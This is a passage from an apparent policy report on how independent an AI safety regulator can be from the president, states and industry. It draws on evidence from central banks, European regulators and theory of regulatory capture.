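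| Channel | What Congress can still do | What the president keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Set qualifications; the Senate can reject a nominee | The choice of nominee |
| Removal | Almost nothing for the commissioners | Power to dismiss them at any time, for any reason |
| Instructions | Write the safety criteria into the statute and require reasons on the record, which courts can review | Power to direct any choice the criteria leave open |
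| Budget | Fund the commission from compulsory fees instead of a yearly grant | Influence over how the commissioners spend the money |
| Staff | Give the people who test models civil-service protection and restrict their later jobs in industry | Control through the commissioners, and more if courts weaken civil-service protection |
| Access to information | Let the commission demand models and records from developers, and require it to report to Congress | A view of unfinished work, and a say in how hard the commission presses a company |
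| Publication | Require publication of test results by a fixed date | Influence over wording and over claims of secrecy |
| Abolition or restructuring | Establish the commission by statute, so that only another statute can abolish it | Power to leave seats empty |

A duty to give reasons makes political instructions riskier. If the commission's own testers found a model dangerous, commissioners who licensed it anyway would have to explain why in a document a court could read. However, this protection is weaker when a licence is granted than when one is refused. A developer that is refused a licence has a strong incentive to sue, while members of the public who fear an accident may struggle to show the particular injury that federal courts require.

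What happens when the commission does nothing also matters. A president can make a regulator passive without breaking any law, because the court regards the choice of which cases to pursue, and how aggressively, as a core executive power. A passive commission holds models back if developers need a licence before release, but lets them all through if developers may release models until somebody objects.

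Voting rules could strengthen that default. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts. Suppose that licensing a model takes four votes out of five and that no party may hold more than three seats. If the president fired the two opposition members, the remaining three could not license anything until the Senate confirmed someone from outside the president's party. The same rule would be harmful for orders to withdraw a model, because firing two members would block them. Congress would therefore have to require fewer votes to withdraw a model than to license one.

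This design has drawbacks. Harmless models would be held up during every political dispute, and the companies affected would press Congress to repeal the rule. The president might also find a compliant independent to fill the seat. The Research Service reports that the Supreme Court has never questioned the procedural rules that apply to agencies generally. But the Court might be less willing to accept a rule written for one agency to deter dismissals.

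Staff protection is the least certain item in the table. Civil-service protections already exclude people in confidential or policy-making positions, and Gorsuch's concurrence cites a 2026 regulation that extends this exception to tens of thousands more posts. Congress could state in the commission's founding law that people who test models do not make policy. That would help staff report test results honestly, even if the commissioners then ignored them.

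A detailed statute would protect the regulator more than any of these measures, because it would leave less for the president to direct. In EU energy law, by contrast, detailed national legislation threatened the regulator's independence. But a detailed AI statute would be hard to write, because Congress would have to predict which tests will still matter in a few years.

### A body that only tests and publishes

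Congress has more freedom to protect an AI body from the president if the body has no power to halt models. The Supreme Court said Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and cited an earlier ruling that "investigative and informative" powers may merely assist the legislature. Congress already has an auditor of this kind, the Government Accountability Office. An AI testing body that reported to Congress would be much safer from the president than CAISI, which lost a director within days.

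The legal risk is greatest if a testing body can force developers to give it access. Roberts also described investigative powers, along with the power to prosecute, as "quintessentially executive", and Sotomayor listed the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates chemical disasters, among the agencies likely to lose their independence. A body that relied on voluntary access would probably be lawful, but developers could shut it out. If it could fine them for refusing, it would look like an agency enforcing the law. A congressional committee could instead subpoena the information for it. Access would then depend on whoever led the committee, which is the dependence on Congress that Roberts described.

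If such a body exercised no executive power, a fixed term and for-cause protection could give its director something like the notice and hearing that Cook won. But Congress should not make a licence depend automatically on the body's findings, because a court could then rule that the body was helping to execute the law.

### State offices

The president cannot dismiss state officials, including those who run New York's AI office. The state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large frontier developers must register by that date with the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT; full name from EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026), which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services. The act covers companies with over $500 million in annual revenue and requires them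 to report safety incidents within 72 hours, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which is less than 0.6% of a covered company's annual revenue.

DIGIT is free of the president but not of the governor, who appoints the head of the department. Governor Kathy Hochul herself announced the office's first full-time hire (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Hochul also has an interest in attracting the industry, and has launched an AI research centre backed by $55 million. The division of labour offers some protection, because the attorney general, whom New Yorkers elect separately, set up her own unit in November 2026 to enforce the act. A governor who wanted to spare a company could put pressure on DIGIT but could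 not dismiss the attorney general.

California has no dedicated AI regulator. Under its law SB 53, in force since January 2026, developers report serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and an elected attorney general can seek penalties in court. A governor therefore has less to capture, but the state also lacks a specialist body whose main job is to understand the models. Narayan (2026) proposes in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* that states exchange confidential safety reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

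Congress can override all of these state laws, which is known as pre-emption. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft bill that would do so for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" and require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

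Senate negotiators were working on a stronger bill in September but had not published a text. The bill would let the federal government block the release of unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A developer could go to federal court to challenge a decision to block its model. The negotiators still disagreed about who should run the safety tests.

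A federal power to block models is much stronger than any power New York or California has. But after *Slaughter* the president would control the officials who use it, and pre-emption would stop state officials from acting when the president preferred not to. Congress could partly offset this by letting state attorneys general enforce the federal rules in court, as they already do under several federal consumer laws.

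## Did legal independence change what central banks do?

Central banks offer the best evidence on whether a legal guarantee of independence changes how an institution behaves. A central bank controls a country's money, mainly by setting interest rates, and the inflation rate shows how it has used that power. Since the 1970s governments have passed hundreds of laws that increased or reduced these banks' independence, so researchers can compare countries with one another and with their own past. Inflation has generally been lower when central banks had more legal independence. But the law has had less effect where governments ignore it, and politicians have often influenced interest rates without changing any law.

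### Why people doubt a promise of low inflation

A government can briefly raise output and employment by causing more inflation than people expected. The inflation lowers the real value of wages agreed beforehand, so companies hire more workers. Once people expect the inflation, they ask for higher wages and the extra jobs disappear. The economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott identified this problem in 1977, and Robert Barro and David Gordon modelled it in 1983 (Athanasopoulos, Masciandaro and Romelli, *Long run inflation*, 2025).

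In a common version of the Barro-Gordon model, π is inflation and e is the inflation people expect. Each percentage point of surprise inflation raises output by *a* points, so output exceeds its normal level by a(π − e). The government would like output to be *k* points above normal and gives this goal a weight of *w*. It also dislikes inflation, so it chooses π to make the following loss as small as possible:

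½π² + ½w(a(π − e) − k)²

Setting the derivative to zero gives:

π = aw(k − a(π − e))

The left side of the equation is the cost of slightly more inflation, and the right side is the benefit. But people know what the government wants, so they expect the inflation it will choose. That makes e equal to π, and the equation reduces to π = awk. Because inflation surprises no one, output stays at its normal level.

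Suppose that a = 1, w = 0.5 and k = 4. If people believed a promise of zero inflation, the government would do best to break it and choose 1.33%, which would raise output by 1.33 points. People can work this out, so they do not believe the promise. They expect 2% instead, because that is the only rate the government would choose when people expect it. The government ends up with 2% inflation, no extra output and a loss of 6, compared with a loss of 4 under a binding promise of zero inflation.

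In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to a central banker who cares less about output than the government does. With w = 0.1, inflation falls to 0.4%, and the government's loss, measured by its own preferences, falls to 4.08. If the government can overrule the banker, people will expect 2% inflation again.

The drawback is a weaker response to shocks. Suppose an oil crisis would cut output by 3 points. The government would let inflation rise by 1 point so that output fell by only 2 points. Rogoff's banker would let inflation rise by 0.27 points and output fall by 2.73. The best choice is therefore someone who worries more about inflation than the government does but still cares about output.

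In this model, independence makes no difference unless the banker's priorities differ from the government's. An independent banker with the government's w of 0.5 would also choose 2% inflation. A minister who can pick a like-minded person to run an independent body may therefore have little reason to give orders.

### How researchers score independence

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti, 1992) introduced an index that later researchers have used and extended. The index scores 16 features of a country's central bank law from 0 to 1, where 1 is the most independent. It covers up to 72 countries, with separate scores for four periods between 1950 and 1989. The table shows how the features combine, using West Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, as an example.

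| Part of the index | Weight | What earns a high score | Bundesbank's score | Score times weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governor | 0.20 | A long term, with little government power to appoint or dismiss | 0.69 | 0.138 |
| Policy formulation | 0.15 | The bank sets monetary policy and prevails in a conflict with the government | 0.67 | 0.100 |
| Objectives | 0.15 | Stable prices are the main or only goal | 1.00 | 0.150 |
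| Limits on lending to the government | 0.50 | The bank may lend little or nothing, and only on strict terms | 0.61 | 0.307 |
| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.695 |

The governor's score of 0.69 is the average of four features. The Bundesbank's head served for more than eight years (1.00), the bank and both political branches shared the appointment (0.75), and the law did not provide for dismissal (1.00). But no rule stopped the governor from holding another government office (0.00). Cukierman and colleagues give the total as 0.69, the highest of any country in the 1980s. The US Federal Reserve scored 0.48 and the Bank of England 0.27.

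Lending has half the weight because a government that can borrow freely from its central bank can make it create money to cover a budget deficit. Cukierman and colleagues acknowledge that the section on objectives measures something other than independence from the government. A bank with one goal scores higher than a bank with several, even if ministers have the same control over both. Equal weights produced much the same results. But Eijffinger and de Haan write in *Central Bank Independence and Accountability* (2026) that indices built mostly on the Cukierman index differ strikingly in the scores they give some central banks.

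Cukierman and colleagues measured independence in practice by counting how often each country changed its central bank governor. Iceland changed governors once in 29 years. In Argentina, the governor's legal term was four years, but by tradition the governor offered to resign whenever the government, or even just the finance minister, changed. Governors there lasted about 13 months on average, although the country's law scored above the median for independence.

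Frequent changes of central bank governor suggest that ministers are replacing anyone who resists them. If governors typically serve for less time than a government, which lasts roughly four to five years according to Cukierman and colleagues, they have little reason to plan beyond the next election. Infrequent changes are harder to interpret, because a governor who always obeys may also keep the job for decades. The term of office set in law was a poor guide to how long governors served, since together with the decade it explained only about 7% of the variation in turnover.

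### Rich and poor countries

In the best-known early study, published in 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers compared 16 rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Countries with more independent central banks had lower and steadier inflation. Their economies did as well as the others, although Rogoff's model had predicted that output would be less stable where central bankers reacted less to shocks. The Congressional Research Service's survey of such research, *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, also reports no effect on output in industrial countries.

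Cukierman and colleagues found that greater legal independence predicted lower inflation in rich countries but not in poorer ones. Among the rich countries, their estimates imply that inflation was about three percentage points lower under a law like West Germany's than under one like Belgium's, which scored 0.17 for independence. There were large exceptions. Japan's law scored only 0.18, but its inflation averaged 3% in the 1980s, the same as West Germany's, because the finance ministry that influenced the bank was strongly opposed to inflation.

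In poorer countries, the turnover of governors was a much better guide to inflation than legal independence was. For the 1980s, the estimates imply annual inflation of about 16% in a country that changed its governor once in ten years and about 64% in one that did so every year. Part of this link probably arises because high inflation discredits a central bank and makes its governor easier to sack. Cukierman and colleagues tested which came first and found that high turnover in one decade predicted higher inflation in the next. High inflation also predicted more turnover, so the two seem to reinforce each other.

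They also split up the legal index and found that the limits on lending accounted for the whole result in rich countries. The rules on the governor, policy formulation and objectives added nothing significant. This finding gets less attention than the previous one but matters more for AI. The Congressional Research Service also links low inflation to indices that measure whether the bank can refuse to finance deficits and whether stable prices are its main goal. It does not mention a similar link for indices of how well the law isolates the bank's board from politics.

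Protecting governors may still help. Countries with strict lending rules often have other protections too, and it is difficult to separate their effects with only a few dozen observations. But a lending limit has a practical advantage over a rule on appointments, because it prohibits a specific act that outsiders can check, rather than only making the governor more likely to refuse to lend.

### Does the law cause low inflation?

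The economist Adam Posen argued in the 1990s that legal independence does not change what central banks do. In his view, countries have low inflation when powerful groups oppose inflation, and the same groups push for an independent central bank and defend it. He had the financial industry particularly in mind, but a public that remembers ruinous inflation could have the same effect. If Posen is right, copying the Bundesbank's statute in a country without such groups would do little to lower inflation.

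The early studies could not settle this because they mostly compared different countries at the same time and had few reforms to examine. Romelli (2024), in *Trends in central bank independence*, counts 35 reforms in the four decades of data from Cukierman and colleagues. Journals might also have published the studies that found an effect and rejected those that did not. Jeroen Klomp and Jakob de Haan tested for this in 2010 by combining 59 studies. They found that journals did favour significant results, but a real link between independence and lower inflation remained after they corrected for this.

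In 2008, Daron Acemoglu and co-authors studied 40 reforms in 52 countries between 1972 and 2005 to see where reform works. They argued that a new law makes little difference where courts and parliaments already restrain the government, because policy is already reasonably good, or where nothing restrains the government, because it can ignore the law. They expected reform to work best between these extremes, and their data broadly supported this. They also warned that a government that can no longer use the central bank to please its supporters may spend more public money on them instead.

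More recent work suggests that the older studies covered too short a period to show the results of reform. Athanasopoulos and colleagues studied 155 countries from 1972 to 2023. Average inflation was 10.2% before each country's largest reform and 5.2% afterwards, but inflation was falling around the world for much of this time, so the raw comparison proves little. They therefore accounted for inflation's persistence from year to year and used a statistical method intended to separate a reform's effect from the conditions that led to it. They estimate that moving from the quarter of countries with the least independent central banks to the quarter with the most independent ones eventually lowers annual inflation by about 3.7 percentage points in advanced economies and 10.3 points in developing ones.

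This reverses the older finding that laws matter mainly in rich countries. Athanasopoulos and colleagues suggest that a central bank with little credibility gains the most from reform, but only after people have seen it keep its word for some years. Jung, Romelli and Farvaque found a similar delay in *Do central bank reforms lead to more monetary discipline?* (2025), which covers the same number of countries and years. Large reforms took ten years to have their full effect on monetary discipline. The effect was greater in countries that had not reversed earlier reforms, and strongest in democracies.

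These results weaken Posen's argument but don't refute it. A country that keeps a reform for ten years probably has influential people who want to keep it, and they may deserve some of the credit for the low inflation. The evidence supports the more limited claim that a law can help if enough people defend it for long enough.

### Pressure without a change in the law

Laws on central banks have mostly moved towards independence. Romelli scores 42 features of each bank's law, including who approves its budget and what happens to its profits. Of the 370 reforms he identified in 155 countries between 1923 and 2023, 279 increased independence and 91 reduced it. From 2016 onwards, 35 reforms increased independence and 7 reduced it.

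*Revisiting Central Bank Independence in the World* (Garriga 2025) is less reassuring. It covers 192 countries, and those that earlier researchers left out tend to be more authoritarian and have less independent central banks. Of the reforms since 2000, 24% reduced independence. Reforms in that period increased independence on most parts of the index, but did not strengthen the protection of governors, which on average weakened in Latin America. Garriga also finds that greater independence is associated with lower inflation, but she presents this as a check on her data and does not claim causation.

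Neither index shows whether politicians interfered with the bank. Binder (2021), in *Political Pressure on Central Banks*, searched analysts' reports on 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018 for signs of interference. In an average year about 10% of the banks were under pressure, nearly always to make borrowing cheaper, and strong legal protection did not prevent it. Inflation was higher and more persistent where banks were under pressure. According to *De Facto and De Jure Central Bank Independence* (2024), which extends this work, about 39% of the banks have faced pressure at least once since 2010. The true figures are probably higher, since analysts can only report pressure they hear about.

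Eijffinger and de Haan conclude from recent research that political pressure frequently changes a central bank's policy, and that populists are not the only politicians who use it. Populists do seem to use it more. *Populism and De Facto Central Bank Independence* used a machine-learning program to sort over 9,000 analyst reports for signs of pressure. It found that populist leaders were more likely than others to press their central bank in public, unless financial markets held them back, and more likely to get the interest rates they wanted. They often did not need to change the bank's legal status to do so. Counting dismissals can also make a bank look more independent than it is, because populists can weaken its legal protection without dismissing its governor, as Scheurer, Sturm and de Haan describe in *Populism and central bank independence*.

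The most detailed evidence on the effects of political pressure comes from the United States. *Political Pressure on the Fed* (Drechsel, 2026) uses the daily schedules of presidents from Franklin Roosevelt in 1933 to Barack Obama in 2016 to identify more than 800 meetings and calls with Federal Reserve officials. Richard Nixon had 160 of these, and Bill Clinton had 6.

A president might meet the Federal Reserve's chair to apply pressure or to get advice during a recession. Drechsel therefore built his analysis around a case where the motive is fairly clear. Nixon wanted cheap credit before the 1972 election and met the chair, his friend Arthur Burns, 34 times in the second half of 1971. Drechsel used a statistical model of the US economy to look for similar episodes, in which contacts rose, interest rates fell and prices went up. He set up the model so that political pressure was the main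 cause of the contacts in late 1971.

He estimates that pressure half as strong as Nixon's, kept up for six months, raises prices by about 7% over the following decade. He found little sign of any gain in output or employment. The results were similar when he added Lyndon Johnson's pressure on the bank in the 1960s as a second case. Because his method assumes that prices rise at first, the more informative findings are the size and persistence of the increase and the lack of a clear gain in output.

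The Barro-Gordon model predicts this outcome, in which a government gets inflation but no extra output. Drechsel thinks it happens partly because the pressure is visible, and people who know that a president is pressuring the central bank come to expect more inflation. Ordinary interest rate cuts did raise output in his data.

Cukierman and colleagues' legal index gives the Federal Reserve the same score, 0.48, in all four periods from the 1950s to the 1980s, and therefore does not reflect any of this. Nixon did not need to change the law to influence Burns, so the statute alone does not distinguish his presidency from Dwight Eisenhower's.

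### How far the comparison with AI goes

The experience of central banks shows that legal protection is worth having, but it works slowly and does not stop politicians from trying to get their way. The same is probably true for AI oversight bodies. The delay is a bigger problem for them, because a new body may have to make its most important decisions long before it has a ten-year record. Rogoff's trade-off may also apply. A safety chief who cares more about preventing accidents than the government does would make a promise of caution more believable, but might hold back a model that could help in an emergency such as a pandemic.

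The finding about lending limits suggests giving an AI body rules that prohibit specific acts, as well as protecting its leaders. For example, a law could bar a regulator from licensing a model until it has published the test results. A minister could still pressure the regulator, but anyone could see whether it had broken the rule. Nobody has tested whether such a rule would work as well for AI regulators as lending limits seem to have worked for central banks.

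Central banks also have three advantages that an AI safety body lacks. The first is a target that everyone can measure. If a central bank gives in to a president, prices eventually rise and the public can see it. No comparable figure exists for the risk of a serious AI accident. Several years without an accident might mean that the safety body is doing well, that it has been lucky, or that the danger was always small. Testing what a model can do is helpful, but it covers only the dangers that somebody thought to test for.

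Inventing a single target for AI safety could make oversight worse. Paul Wachtel and Mario Blejer argue in an article for the Cato Institute that the emphasis on independence led central banks in rich countries to see their role too narrowly, so they overlooked risks to financial stability and were badly prepared for the 2008 crisis. An AI body that had to keep one test score below a limit could likewise neglect dangers the score didn't measure.

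Central banks also have their own income, mostly from the assets they hold, and many can pay their staff without asking parliament for money. Lawmakers can still interfere with their finances, which is why 12 of Romelli's 42 criteria concern a bank's capital, budget and profits. An AI body normally has to rely on public money or industry fees.

Finally, investors make borrowing more expensive for a government that attacks its central bank. Those who hold government bonds lose money when inflation rises, so they demand higher interest if they think a president will succeed in pressuring the bank. They respond quickly. In an article for ProMarket, Drechsel cites research showing that President Trump's criticism of the Federal Reserve shifted market expectations of its policy. With AI, investors might instead welcome political pressure, because those who own shares in a developer may profit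 if a safety body becomes more lenient, and the people an accident would harm don't have the financial leverage that bondholders have.

An AI body has no inflation rate or bond market to reveal political pressure on it, so records of who contacted it are more valuable than they are for a central bank. Drechsel could do his research only because US archives keep a detailed log of each president's day. A public log of ministers' and developers' contacts with an AI body would let outsiders notice if meetings became more frequent shortly before the body changed its position on a model. The log would not prove pressure, since some of those meetings would be harmless.

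## Do other regulators behave as independently as their statutes say?

A strong statute seems to give a regulator some independence in practice, but as a side effect, governments appoint more of their political allies to regulators they cannot command. Most of the evidence comes from Western Europe, where political scientists have compared the statutes of regulators in seven fields, from energy and telecoms to food safety, with what happened to the people who ran them.

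### How to score a statute

The main measure of formal independence outside central banking is Gilardi's index, which has five equally weighted parts. Gilardi (2005), in *The Formal Independence of Regulators*, used it to score 106 regulators in 17 countries from 0 to 1.

| Part of the index | What earns a high score |
|---|---|
| Head of the agency | A long term with no reappointment; someone other than a minister makes the appointment; no dismissal over policy; no other government job; a legal requirement that the head be independent |
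| Management board | The same six rules, applied to board members |
| Relations with government and parliament | The law states that the agency is independent; few duties to report; nobody except a court can overturn its decisions |
| Money and organisation | Industry fees instead of a government grant; the agency controls its own budget, structure and hiring |
| Powers | The agency regulates alone and does not share the job with a ministry |

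About a fifth of the regulators scored 0, because a ministry did the job itself. None scored above 0.83.

The index's scores are partly guesswork. A regulator scores 0.50 if parliament appoints its head and 0.25 if the cabinet does, but nobody has shown that parliament's choice is twice as independent. Hanretty and Koop, in *Measuring the Formal Independence of Regulatory Agencies*, used data on 175 regulators to work out which legal protections tend to occur together. They dropped the question of who appoints the head and the board because either it had little connection with the other protections or Gilardi's ranking of the answers did not fit the data. A statute can therefore look strong in most respects and still let a minister choose the regulator's leaders.

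### Does a strong statute change what happens?

Actual independence is harder to score than the independence set out in statute, so researchers infer it from how often agency heads leave early, whether they leave when the government changes, and which appointees have ties to a party. Counting the decisions that a government overturns would miss cases where the agency had already decided as the government wanted.

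Maggetti (2007), in *De facto independence after delegation*, compared 16 Western European regulators using fuzzy-set analysis. This method scores each regulator from 0 to 1 on traits such as formal independence, then checks which combinations of traits and other conditions go with independence in practice, rather than estimating each factor's average effect. Formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older regulators tended to be more independent of politicians, as did regulators with strong statutes in countries with several veto players. Regulators active in European networks were more independent of industry.

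Gilardi and Maggetti also report a simple regression on 16 regulators, in which formal independence accounts for only 5% of the variation in actual independence. Germany's financial regulator was more independent in practice than on paper, and Sweden's was the reverse. But 16 cases are too few to rule out a real effect. The estimated slope is 0.37 with a standard error of 0.43, so a slope of 0.8 would fit the data about as well as a slope of zero.

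*Shall the law set them free?* (Hanretty and Koop, 2012), a larger study, did find an effect. It used the terms of 321 heads of 87 regulators in 17 countries, and combined how often the head changed and how often a new head followed within six months of a change of government into one score for actual independence. After allowing for the rule of law and the number of veto players, it found that regulators with more independence in their statutes were modestly more independent in practice. An increase of one standard deviation in formal independence raised actual independence by about a quarter of a standard deviation. An increase of one standard deviation in the rule of law, roughly the difference between Spain and the United Kingdom, had by far the largest effect.

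After the 2004 election, Greece's new government replaced the entire board of the country's financial markets regulator. Hanretty and Koop calculate that Greece would need to become as law-abiding as Norway and adopt one of the three strongest statutes in their sample to make this regulator as independent as Germany's.

Their result is fragile. The effect of the statute is no longer statistically significant if they count new heads within nine or twelve months of a change of government instead of six. Before adjusting for other factors, formal and actual independence are almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.03). Countries with a weaker rule of law may write stronger statutes to compensate, which could hide any benefit the statutes have.

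Governments rarely dismissed anyone outright. In most of the political departures that Hanretty and Koop describe, the government declined to reappoint the official. Portugal's government did this to Abel Mateus, the head of its competition authority, after he clashed with ministers over his action against former state-owned utilities.

### Why governments place allies in protected posts

In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) looked at who gets appointed, identifying 786 heads, deputy heads and board members who took up their posts in 16 countries between 1996 and 2013. He counted appointees as government allies if they had held office for a governing party, stood as its candidate, worked for its politicians or joined it, or if the press described them as close to it.

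Government allies made up 14% of the fifth of appointees with the weakest legal protection and 35% of the fifth with the strongest. After adjustment for the agency's size and age, the type of post, and differences between countries or fields of regulation, the estimated chance that a typical appointee was an ally rose from 3% at the bottom of the scale of legal protection to between 26% and 28% at the top. The scale covers only the rules on agency heads and board members. It gives extra points where ministers do not make the appointment, which should have made this result less likely.

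The likely reason is that a minister who can give a regulator orders, or sack its head, can work with almost anyone in the post. Without those powers, the minister's best chance of getting the decisions they want is to appoint someone who will make them unprompted. A long, secure term makes that appointment even more valuable, because the appointee may stay beyond the next election.

Patronage might instead come first, since countries where parties hand out many public jobs may need stronger statutes to convince investors that regulators will be fair. Ennser-Jedenastik found that the pattern also held between regulators in the same country, though, so national habits can't explain all of it. Politicians might also simply want good jobs for their friends and find it harder to place them in ministries. But he cites research on 15 European democracies which found that parties now use such appointments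 mainly to control public bodies, and less to reward supporters. The odds that an ally held the post were almost three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts, but this fits both motives, because the top job is also the best reward.

Governments may give the strongest protection to the regulators that matter most, and want allies there regardless of that protection. This explanation is harder to rule out. He took staff numbers into account, but they are only a rough guide to a regulator's importance. Journalists also write more about prominent regulators, so party ties may be easier to discover there.

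A party tie does not prove that an appointee takes orders. Ennser-Jedenastik notes in *Political Appointments and Regulatory Outcomes* that few researchers have tested whether partisan appointees decide cases differently. Most appointees had no visible tie to a governing party, even at the best-protected regulators. This makes his result easier to reconcile with Thatcher's conclusion in *Regulation after delegation* that European regulators were well insulated from party politics.

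The study nevertheless casts doubt on low turnover as a sign of independence. A government's ally in a secure post has little reason to leave while that government lasts, and the law protects the ally after the government loses power. An earlier study by Ennser-Jedenastik found evidence of this protection. Agency heads with ties to an opposition party tended to lose their jobs where legal independence was weak, but not where it was strong. Hanretty and Koop's measure would count a regulator that keeps such a head as independent, although the head may still be loyal to the previous government. Some governments may intend their allies to stay on in this way. Gilardi found that regulators had more formal independence in countries where governments often lost power to rivals with different aims, except where power changed hands so often that the losers could expect to return soon.

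### What this means for data protection authorities

EU data protection authorities are an extreme case, because the GDPR strongly protects them from instructions and dismissal but lets the government choose their members.

Two authorities could both comply with the GDPR and still score differently on Gilardi's index. In each, the government appoints the head (0.25) and may not dismiss the head over policy (0.67). National law also bars the head from other government jobs (1.00) and requires the government to choose someone independent (1.00). The first authority's head serves four years (0.40), and the government may renew the term as often as it likes (0.00). The second authority's head serves seven years (0.80) and cannot be reappointed (1.00). If all six rules count equally, the first authority scores 0.55 and the second 0.79.

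The second head can displease the government at less risk, but whoever the government chooses now serves for seven years. If the same rules apply to the board, Ennser-Jedenastik's estimates imply that the odds of a government ally getting the job are about twice as high at the second authority. This is an extrapolation, because his sample contains no data protection authorities.

The single term is probably still the better design, given how often governments get rid of regulators by not reappointing them. A single term would be safer if the government had to share the choice of regulator with parliament, which would raise the score for appointment from 0.25 to 0.75. Sharing the choice would also be safer for an AI regulator, because a law that gives its head a long, secure term but lets one minister fill the post protects that minister's choice as much as it protects the regulator.

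An authority will open few cases if politicians give it too little money for investigators, even if its head's job is secure. Gilardi's index misses this because it covers who funds the authority and who controls its budget, but not whether the money is enough.

### When custom stops protecting regulators

Legal protection may make no visible difference for years and then suddenly matter. In 2010 the US Supreme Court struck down protection from removal for members of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of listed companies, but left similar protection in place at other agencies. In an article for ProMarket, Jones, Lindley and Smith compare how often members of the board and leaders of those other agencies left before their terms ended.

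For at least eight years, the loss of protection had no detectable effect on early departures from the board. Between 2018 and 2022, it increased them by more than 300%. A single decision, to fire every member of this small board after the 2020 election, probably explains much of the increase.

The researchers think that legal protection had previously added little because both parties accepted that presidents should leave such agencies alone, and mostly agreed with what the agencies did. That could also explain why the rule of law mattered so much in Hanretty and Koop's data. Where ministers respect independent bodies out of habit, a statute has little interference to prevent, and a study of such a period will underestimate the statute's value. The article, published before the *Slaughter* ruling, warned that the Supreme Court might abolish removal protection just when it had started to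 matter.

A government that has stopped respecting a regulator's independence can also try to change the law. *National de-delegation in multi-level settings* (2022) examines how conflicts over politically sensitive fields such as energy can lead politicians to take back powers they gave regulators. Yesilkagit, Papadopoulos and Coban (2025), in *The Global Retreat of the Regulatory State?*, list Hungary, Poland, Brazil and Turkey among the countries where populist governments have weakened or taken control of regulators. They argue that many regulators are easier targets than courts or central banks because they have no large group of supporters to defend them. They add that research on regulators under populist governments is still scant.

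Recent work on independence from companies also finds that formal rules are not enough. Antoine (2026), in *Who's behind the wheel?*, applied fuzzy-set analysis to 12 bodies that set technical rules for the internet. She judged their independence by how many of their board members worked for companies or business associations and how many staff they had of their own. Strong formal rules produced independence only in combination with other conditions, such as the body's age, press coverage or a less technical subject. The telecoms standards arm of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, scored well on independence despite weak rules because it was old and well known.

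Younger bodies were independent in practice only when they had strong rules, a lot of press coverage and a fairly untechnical subject. The clearest example was ICANN, which manages internet domain names. This is discouraging for AI oversight bodies, which are new and deal with a very technical subject. But the 12 cases cover few of the possible combinations, and Antoine had to judge how technical each subject was from the wording of mission statements.

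### Independent or merely obedient?

None of these studies shows how often a regulator that never clashes with the government is independent, and how often it is obedient or simply agrees with it. Hanretty and Koop accept that a head may keep the job by being subservient, but they assume this is rare. They point out that only 26 heads in their data served for 12 years or more. Of these, 18 led regulators where no head had left within six months of a change of government, which Hanretty and Koop take as a sign that those 18 were not subservient. But a head who adapted to each new government would also have kept the job.

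Their biographical evidence is more convincing. Valfrid Paulsson, the longest-serving head in the sample, ran Sweden's environmental regulator. He successfully opposed one government's plan to dam a river and later served under two conservative governments. A few cases like this can reveal more than a long period without conflict, because they show how the regulator acted when it disagreed with the government.

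An independent regulator also does not necessarily do its job well. *Political Independence, Accountability, and the Quality of Regulatory Decision-Making* (2016) found that, in 30 OECD countries, competition authorities with more formal independence did better work. Gilardi and Maggetti, however, describe research on regulators' performance as inconclusive. They cite Britain's Financial Services Authority, which was independent in law and in practice but failed to prevent the financial crisis.

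An AI regulator could make political influence easier to detect by having its testers record their recommendations before its leaders decide. If the leaders often overruled warnings about models from companies the government favoured, but rarely overruled warnings about other companies' models, outsiders would have good reason to suspect such influence. The method would fail if the testers had also learned to avoid unwelcome findings.

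## How do companies influence the bodies that oversee them?

Companies can influence a regulator by offering its staff better-paid jobs, supplying information it cannot get elsewhere, and lobbying for years over details that few voters notice. Unlike ministers, they can rarely appoint or dismiss regulators. Researchers have found clear signs of favouritism in one US agency but little sign of it in others, and the prospect of a job in industry sometimes seems to make officials tougher.

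### Why a small industry can defeat a large public

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually obtain regulation for their own benefit. One of his examples was the US limit on oil imports, which raised the price of petroleum and cost Americans at least $5 billion a year, or about $25 each. That was too little to make most people study oil policy or change their vote. The oil industry valued the limit at about $2.5 billion, easily enough to pay for lobbyists and campaign contributions. A politician who opposed the industry would get little thanks from the public and might face a well-funded opponent at the next election.

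Stigler also argued that the oil companies sought import limits instead of cash because cash would have drawn new companies into the industry to claim a share, whereas import limits favoured the refiners already in business. He therefore expected any industry with enough political power to ask the state to keep out competitors. The US airline regulator, for example, had not allowed any new major carrier since its creation in 1938.

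He tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their business, while farmers wanted to use heavy trucks. States set higher limits where farms had more trucks, roads were better, and railways mostly carried goods over long distances and so faced less competition from trucks. These three factors explained half of the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. However, good roads and farmers' needs are also sensible reasons for a higher limit, so only the railway result clearly suggests that an industry influenced the limits.

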